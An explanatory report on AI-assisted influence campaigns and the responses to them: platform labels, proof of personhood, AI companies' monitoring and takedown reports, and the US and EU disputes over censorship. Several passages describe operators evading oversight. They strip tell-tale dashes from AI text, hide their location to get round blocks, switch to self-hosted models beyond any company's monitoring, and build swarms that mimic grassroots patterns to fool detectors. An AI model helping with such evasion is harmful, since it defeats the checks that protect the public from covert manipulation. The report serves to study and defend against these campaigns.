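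Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025. In January it announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers there. Meta had reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false, but it said it would not do this to posts that received notes. The change concerned false claims, and Meta kept its separate policy against networks of fake accounts.

### Marks on AI content

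A different kind of label shows whether AI made an image or video. Some AI companies use a standard called Content Credentials to attach a signed record of which tool created each file. The record is useful only if platforms keep and display it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with this kind of record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

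Text is harder to mark as AI-generated because anyone can reword it. Operators in two campaigns that OpenAI exposed tried to hide their use of AI by removing the long dashes it often produced. This left a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian news site.

Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that telling people an AI had written a policy argument did not reduce its effect on them. A label also doesn't show that the poster is dishonest, because many honest people use AI, for example to write in a second language. A hundred fake citizens mislead readers by posing as real people, whether a human or an AI wrote their posts.

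### Proving that an account belongs to one person

Proof of personhood is meant to stop one operator from posing as many people. In one version, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described in 2024, a trusted organisation checks that someone is a real person and issues a single digital credential. The holder can use it to open one account on each website without revealing her name. Cryptography stops her from using the same credential to open a second account there, and stops different websites from linking her accounts.

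Such a system would make fake citizens more expensive, though people could still rent out their credentials. At $20 per credential, a hundred fake citizens would cost $2,000 instead of $8. A government could probably afford that, but a lone operator in Bangladesh might not be able to.

In their *Science* paper on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues call stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder. They also point out that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They recommend letting verified people post anonymously, rechecking accounts periodically, and charging small fees.

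In 2023 X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines a dollar a year to post, but it published no evidence that this reduced the number of bots. A year earlier it had sold verification badges without properly checking identities, and someone used one to pose as the drug company Eli Lilly and announce that insulin was free.

South Korea required large websites to check commenters' real identities from 2007. Abusive comments hardly fell, and in 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company. The Constitutional Court struck the law down the next year. A well-designed anonymous credential would avoid that kind of leak, but nobody has shown that one works across a major social platform.

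### What AI companies add

AI companies can see parts of a campaign that a social media platform can't, because operators tell the model what they want. In a Russian campaign aimed at Africa, a ChatGPT user asked for an article arguing that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and said the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The user also pasted in Russian instructions that seemed to come from a manager.

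An AI company can refuse to help, but the operators may carry on without it. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and OpenAI found almost no engagement with the posts that remained. The platforms probably did more to limit the campaign than the refusal did.

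Another Russian case suggests that removing operators' means of distribution matters more than stopping them from generating text. A single prompt produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on different X accounts. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

Banned operators can move to another model. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that returned a year after the company exposed it and also used other companies' tools to make videos. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement described teams running DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, where no AI company could monitor them.

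AI companies may help most by providing information. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that started its investigation of a Russian campaign in Africa. OpenAI then found a user's work on Facebook pages, which Meta banned, and on African news sites that published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who apparently doesn't exist.

Information from OpenAI led Meta to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that people in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute, but that the articles on its website didn't come from OpenAI's models. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Meta found activity that OpenAI couldn't see in its own records, including about $6,400 spent on Facebook and Instagram ads. The Council on Foreign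 Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute's website listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI says a few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but it doesn't know how they were connected to the operators.

This monitoring has drawbacks for genuine users. A campaigner planning a lawful protest may not want a company to examine her drafts. OpenAI also blocks access from Russia. The operators got round this with software that hides their location, and a Russian dissident would have to do the same.

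### Safeguards proposed against swarms

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any defence to be foolproof. They want to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be caught. Companies and researchers have tried parts of their plan.

| Proposal | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| Watch constantly for statistically unlikely agreement between accounts, with public audits | Platforms already look for coordination, but Meta's 2026 report gives no error rates |
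| Test detectors on simulated swarms | Researchers have done this on copies of social networks |
| Let users see, hide or downgrade posts that a swarm probably wrote | No major platform offers this |
| Answer detected manipulation with clearly labelled AI agents | AI has corrected false beliefs in experiments, but not under the public oversight the plan requires |
| Discount fake engagement and stop paying for it | Platforms do some of both and publish few results |
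| Publish audited figures on bot traffic | No major platform does this routinely |
| Set up a shared "AI Influence Observatory" | Companies exchange leads privately, and no such body exists |

The observatory would be a network of universities, charities and international organisations that pool evidence and publish verified reports. It could have helped with the Burke Institute, because OpenAI and Meta each held part of the evidence. It would depend on companies sharing data, and some now share less than before.

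Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could train a swarm to imitate the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement. They also warn that a swarm could abuse user-controlled filters by approving its own posts and reporting those of its opponents. They consider labelled counter-agents perhaps the most dangerous proposal, because a government could use them to suppress dissent.

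### What companies disclose

Twitter used to give outsiders the most useful evidence. From 2018 it released the posts of many networks it had removed, so researchers could check who the accounts had imitated and whether anyone had paid attention. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations between 2019 and 2024, using data from Twitter and other platforms.

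Twitter's last big release, which covered the six networks aimed at the 2022 midterms, came the day before Elon Musk bought the company, later renamed X. By early 2024, X had largely stopped taking part in arrangements for sharing information about such networks with other companies, according to a Washington Post report that DiResta cites. The Stanford researchers found 81 accounts still active on X that Meta had already linked to China. X made an announcement about Chinese accounts in August 2026, nearly three months after OpenAI's report on the data-centre campaign, but released no data with the announcement.

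Meta still publishes detailed case reports, but less often than before. It issued them monthly for most of 2020 and 2021 and quarterly from 2022, and its August 2026 report mainly covers half a year. Meta gives the number of accounts and followers for each network, usually states any advertising spending it found, and shares technical clues that help other companies search for the same operators. In 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts. The replacement is open to approved researchers but not to most newsrooms.

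As of 2025, Google and TikTok also published regular lists of the networks they removed. Google's bulletins usually gave the number of YouTube channels and a sentence or two about each campaign, while TikTok also gave follower counts. Neither company normally included the posts, so readers couldn't check its conclusions.

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish some of the fullest descriptions of how influence campaigns work. But they choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel rather than typical. Nobody can use these published cases to work out how common influence operations are, or whether a company's safeguards are improving.

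### What a company gains or loses by acting

Advertisers pay for audiences, and fake accounts can make a platform look busier than it is. A platform that searches harder for fakes may therefore have to report fewer users and less activity. In 2022 Twitter told investors that fake accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to. Elon Musk disputed the figure when he tried to abandon his purchase of the company.

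Advertising revenue from covert campaigns gives platforms a much weaker reason to tolerate them. Meta's August 2026 report gave spending figures for five of the networks, totaling about $56,900, which the company takes in roughly every ten seconds. Scam advertising is far more lucrative. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

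Platforms also lose if fake activity drives real users away, so Schroeder and colleagues expect companies to keep it at a level users will tolerate rather than try to eliminate it. Announcing the removal of a network can bring good publicity, but it also shows that the network's operators got onto the platform. A company that stops looking for networks will have fewer removals to announce, and independent audits would make it harder to present that drop as success.

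## Government action and the charge of censorship

Someone wrongly suspended from one platform can usually post on another, but a government can pressure every platform at once or prosecute the speaker, so its mistakes are harder to escape. Who decides that speech is manipulation, and what they must prove first, therefore partly determines whether defenders can counter campaigns without silencing genuine speakers.

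### Why critics distrust the people who decide

Officials and researchers have political opinions, which may affect what they investigate. In 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), a group of American research organisations led by the Stanford Internet Observatory, tracked rumours about the presidential election. It had expected foreign governments to start many of them, but DiResta (2026), who helped lead the EIP, writes in *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* that most came from President Trump and his circle. The EIP's work therefore affected one party more than the other, which could reflect bias, a real difference in how many false claims each side was making, or both.

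Neither "disinformation" nor "censorship" has a clear definition. Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026), an article very critical of those who allege censorship, accepts that the disinformation field developed without clearly defining the term. Early in the pandemic, Facebook demoted what it called conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus. It later removed claims that the virus was man-made, then dropped that ban in May 2021 as more scientists called for an investigation. Mike Benz, the most prolific promoter of the idea of a "censorship-industrial complex", runs a group that applied the word "censorship" to an online game that teaches teenagers how propaganda works.

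Government pressure on platforms is hard to see because much of it takes place in private emails and meetings, and a company that fears an antitrust case may prefer to give way quietly. In 2021 a White House official, unhappy with Facebook's handling of vaccine claims, wrote to the company that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it". The public learned of such messages mainly through lawsuits and congressional subpoenas.

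Finally, officials are more likely to misjudge support for unpopular views. A burst of support for an opinion looks fake to an official who believes that hardly anyone holds it. The interior secretary who called opposition to data centres "not organic" may have made this mistake. Detection software can have a similar bias, as the test on Telegram channels showed.

### Judging the account instead of the opinion

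The best reply to these objections is that a rule can target false identity and deceptive conduct instead of content. An investigator can establish that one operator is posing as a hundred citizens of Ohio without deciding whether the views posted about taxes are right. The evidence concerns phones, logins and payments, and officials can check it equally well whether or not they agree with the message. Such a rule avoids most of the problems with the term "disinformation".

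A rule based on a story's origin rather than its truth doesn't remove bias from the choice of whom to investigate, and investigators can also get the origin wrong. In October 2020 several platforms suppressed a newspaper report about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. They believed the story came from a Russian hacking operation, which the FBI had warned them might happen. The laptop was genuine, and the platforms needed better evidence before acting. Because their mistake was about the story's origin, they could have made it under such a rule too.

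Governments can also inform platforms without threatening them. Nora Benavidez of Free Press, an American advocacy group, argues that officials should sometimes give companies facts, particularly about foreign interference. An intelligence service may be the only body that knows a network belongs to a foreign army. Officials could publish each message they send to a platform after a short delay, unless doing so would expose a source. This would make hidden pressure much harder. A determined government could still abuse its power, but courts and journalists would have a record to check.

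### The American dispute

Critics mainly claim that the American government got private groups to do what the constitution forbids it from doing itself. The journalist Michael Shellenberger, who examined internal Twitter documents at Elon Musk's invitation, told a House subcommittee that agencies, contractors and platforms had "conspired to censor ordinary Americans" for holding disfavoured views (Shellenberger, 2023). A document in the record of the same hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) alleges that CISA, the federal agency that helps protect elections from hackers, created the EIP, which then urged platforms to censor citizens and politicians. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee accused CISA of essentially outsourcing the flagging of posts to outside groups.

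Matt Taibbi, who also worked on the Twitter documents, told Type Investigations that he doesn't see this as a dispute between left and right. He thinks that Twitter's decisions in 2020 were slanted against American conservatives but that other governments and companies used the same techniques against the left as well.

Critics also accused the State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC), whose job was to counter foreign propaganda, of censorship. In *Government-Funded Censors Violated Congress's Mandate to Target Only Foreign Disinformation* (2023), the conservative magazine The Federalist accused the GEC of paying for projects that also targeted Americans. The GEC had given about $100,000 for work abroad to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites for advertisers. In 2022 the group's list of the ten riskiest American sites included The Federalist and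 the libertarian magazine Reason. Even if none of the money paid for that list, publications have a fair grievance when a government funds a group that can cost them their advertising.

Foreign and domestic speech are also hard to separate online. Siegel (2023), another critic, told the Senate that a former head of the GEC had complained about a privacy law that protects Americans, because a web page does not show whether its writer is American. The complaint was accurate, but it is also a reason to worry about what such an office might collect.

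Congress voted to defund the GEC in 2024, and the State Department closed its smaller successor in April 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the closure had ended "government-sponsored censorship". James Rubin, who used to run the GEC, called it "unilateral disarmament".

DiResta replies that the EIP was neither secret nor under government control. The EIP published a 292-page report in March 2021 that described the GEC's participation. It handled 639 relevant reports, or "tickets", most of which its own analysts had opened. When it told platforms about posts that seemed to break their rules, the platforms took no visible action on 65% of the links, labelled 21%, removed 13% and put a warning screen over 1%. DiResta says the removals were mostly of straightforward violations such as phishing and fake official accounts.

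These figures suggest that the platforms didn't have to obey. But platforms acted on about a third of the links, weeks before an election, and some of those links led to political claims by real Americans. A person can reasonably object to federal employees contributing to that process even if nobody threatened anyone.

### What the Supreme Court did and did not decide

In 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies, and five social media users joined them. They alleged that the officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts about covid and elections. A judge in Louisiana agreed and ordered several agencies to stop, and an appeals court upheld much of his order. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's ruling by six votes to three.

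The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) only on standing, the right to bring a case at all. The plaintiffs wanted an order against future government pressure on platforms, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of something an official did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they needed to connect a particular official, platform and topic to a particular plaintiff's posts, and to show that the official had acted before the platform did. Most of the plaintiffs couldn't show this. Facebook had expanded its covid rules before the White House began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule. Barrett also wrote that many of the trial judge's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous".

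The court didn't decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, so the case doesn't prove that they acted lawfully. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito concluded that the White House had coerced Facebook, which "repeatedly yielded" (Howe, *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*). Two months later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Congress that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company over covid posts, including jokes, but that the decision to remove posts was Meta's own.

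The White House's messages to Facebook support the charge of censorship better than anything about the Election Integrity Partnership does, because the White House can threaten a company with new laws and a university can't. The messages are weaker evidence against action on influence operations, since the posts in question came mostly from real people using their own names.

A few weeks before Murthy, the court ruled unanimously in a case brought by the National Rifle Association that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. Murthy makes that rule hard for users to enforce. In *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, Sperry (2024) argues that such pressure may now go unchallenged unless the platforms sue, which a company that has given in has little reason to do.

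In March 2026 the Trump administration settled *Missouri v. Biden*, a case its predecessor had fought. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains that the agreement bars the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening to punish five platforms unless they suppress protected speech. The agreement draws a sensible line between coercing and informing, since the agencies may still give companies information that they "are free to use as they wish" and may say publicly that a post is wrong.

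Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms* reports that the government admitted no wrongdoing in the *Missouri v. Biden* settlement, and that the agreement protects only the individual plaintiffs and officials of the two states. Senator Eric Schmitt, who brought the original case as Missouri's attorney general, announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, 2026). But the two sides agreed by then, so nobody argued the opposing side.

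The agreement also does not restrain the White House or the Justice Department. In October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that Facebook had removed a group tracking immigration agents in Chicago after her department contacted the company. In *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*, the law professor Eric Goldman accuses the Trump administration of openly pressuring platforms to censor. A rule against coercion does little good if each political party enforces it only against the other.

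### The end of Stanford's work and the files of August 2026

In 2023 two of the Murthy plaintiffs also sued researchers, naming DiResta, Stanford and others as defendants. The suit concerned what America First Legal, the group that brought it, calls a "mass-surveillance and censorship program" in its announcement *VICTORY*. A judge dismissed the suit in the summer of 2026. According to DiResta, years of evidence-gathering had not shown that the EIP caused the removal of the plaintiffs' posts.

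By then the Stanford Internet Observatory had stopped its work on elections and influence operations. DiResta says Stanford spent at least a million dollars responding to lawsuits and investigations. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* blames this pressure for the closure. In 2024 Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure, and said the observatory's founding grants were running out. Both could have contributed. With the closure, the public lost an independent check on platforms' claims about foreign networks.

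On 21 August 2026 Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, published internal documents that she said proved the GEC had used the EIP for "censorship-by-proxy". She argued that the GEC couldn't lawfully target Americans, so it had passed the work to universities and charities. Her main example was a ticket about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists discussed how to respond to the election. The GEC analyst who filed it reported being unable to investigate further because Americans might be involved, but said foreign outlets were likely to spread the clips.

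DiResta points out that the same analyst reported three days later that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, had done so. Of the GEC's 15 tickets, 13 named a foreign state outlet or proxy, and the EIP raised only nine with platforms. Rogers also wrote that the project had "tracked nearly half a million Tweets" about the calls. Researchers arrived at that figure after the election by measuring how widely the story had spread, not by counting suppressed posts.

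DiResta was defending her own work, but a House committee published the tickets in 2023, so anyone can check her count. Her article doesn't address some of the critics' stronger evidence. Revolver News, in an article that Red Badger (2026) reposted as *New evidence of Obama and Biden's scheme to spy on Americans*, quotes a GEC employee who planned to work on the project "nearly full time" until election day, and emails celebrating "quick action" by Twitter and TikTok. The site is strongly partisan, but if the quotations are accurate, at least some staff wanted platforms to act, even though none of the tickets included a removal request. The video-call ticket also supports a narrow version of Rogers's complaint, because an analyst who wasn't allowed to investigate Americans passed their speech to people who were, but fifteen tickets can't support a claim of mass censorship.

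Less than a week later, Rogers praised X for exposing the suspected Chinese accounts that posted about data centres, calling it a shift towards "counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replied that Stanford and the old Twitter used to do exactly that.

Exposure can also endanger people. On 1 December, *Release of USAID files raises fears* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that current and former officials were hurrying to warn USAID's foreign partners because newly public records revealed who had worked with the aid agency. The administration had dismantled USAID partly over accusations of censorship. Hostile governments can now portray its civil society partners as American fronts. People may then stop listening to these groups, or their members may be imprisoned.

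### The European approach

The EU's Digital Services Act places duties on platforms. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to elections and "civic discourse", and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must consider fake accounts and automated manipulation, and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

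The Act leaves EU and national law to define illegal content, but a platform's duty to reduce risks can also affect lawful speech. The term "civic discourse" is at least as open to interpretation as "disinformation", and a company that fears a large fine has more reason to hide a questionable post than to defend it. Benz and other American critics add that platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, so Americans might become subject to European standards. As a partial safeguard, the Act requires platforms to tell users why their posts were removed and to let them appeal.

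The duty to share data is easier to defend. Researchers can request access to public posts, and since October 2025 those approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. Such data could show how many real people saw a campaign.

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for selling "verified" badges without meaningful identity checks, keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers. All three complaints concern what people can find out about who is speaking or paying, not a failure to remove content. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems (BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026), and Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026) reports that X has half a year to carry it out. X is still challenging the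 fine in court, and the American government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

The Commission has also opened cases that come closer to judging political speech. In December 2024, after Romania annulled its election, the Commission began investigating whether TikTok had done enough about coordinated fake activity and paid political content. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to get.

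After the fine against X, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, all of whom had campaigned for stricter moderation, including the head of the Global Disinformation Index. Rubio called them "agents of the censorship-industrial complex". A judge has temporarily blocked the bans as "likely viewpoint discriminatory". Excluding people for their opinions is a clearer case of a government punishing speech than fining a company over misleading badges.

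### Narrower rules

Since 2019 California has prohibited people from using an undisclosed bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law puts little burden on dissidents, who can still withhold their names. But it misses a lot, including the Chinese comments about electricity prices, which weren't about an election, and posts that people write themselves while posing as invented citizens. The danger would be a government enforcing such a law so strictly that every user had to show identification to prove they were human.

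Requiring influencers to disclose their sponsors would deal with hidden payments. American federal rules require a sponsor's name on paid online political advertisements, but generally don't make an influencer reveal that a campaign paid for a post. The EU's stricter advertising rules took effect in October 2025, and Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements there instead of complying. Honest candidates therefore lost a cheap way to reach voters. Small donors to an unpopular cause could face reprisals if the law made their names public, so a disclosure rule should apply only above a substantial sum.

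Foreign-agent laws are the easiest of these measures to turn against dissenters. The American law of 1938 requires people who do political work at the direction of a foreign government, company or other foreign principal to register and label their material. Russia's version began in 2012 with charities that received foreign money and now covers anyone the authorities consider "under foreign influence", whether or not they are paid. People designated under it must label even their social media posts. Such a law is much safer if prosecutors have to prove that someone acted on a foreign client's orders, because a grant or a shared opinion is then not enough. In the United States, this test would protect a local group that opposes a data centre and happens to agree with the Chinese government about it.

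Criminal law can reach some operators without new rules about speech. In July 2024 the American authorities seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024) describes how staff at RT, the state broadcaster, developed AI software that invented people, many of them supposedly American, and how Russia's security service operated it. X suspended the remaining accounts. Russian intelligence had paid for American domains to register the accounts, so the legal case rested on sanctions and money-laundering laws, and prosecutors didn't have to show that any post was false.

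Gary Restaino, one of the prosecutors, went too far when he said that ideas in American debate "should be generated by Americans, for Americans". In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court held that they had a right to receive it. The bot farm's operators did wrong by inventing Americans, not by spreading Russian opinions. The action probably did the operators little lasting damage, because the government announced no arrests and replacement accounts are cheap.

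Penalties for fake comments to officials carry the least risk for dissenters, provided they apply only to someone who knowingly signs another person's name without permission. An investigator can check by asking the supposed author, as New York's did in the net neutrality case, without considering which side the comment took. The rule should not apply to a resident who has an AI write her letter and then chooses to send it. It also wouldn't cover comments from invented people, so agencies would need a separate rule against those. An official could still abuse either rule by investigating only the comments that oppose him, which is a reason to check a random sample from both sides.
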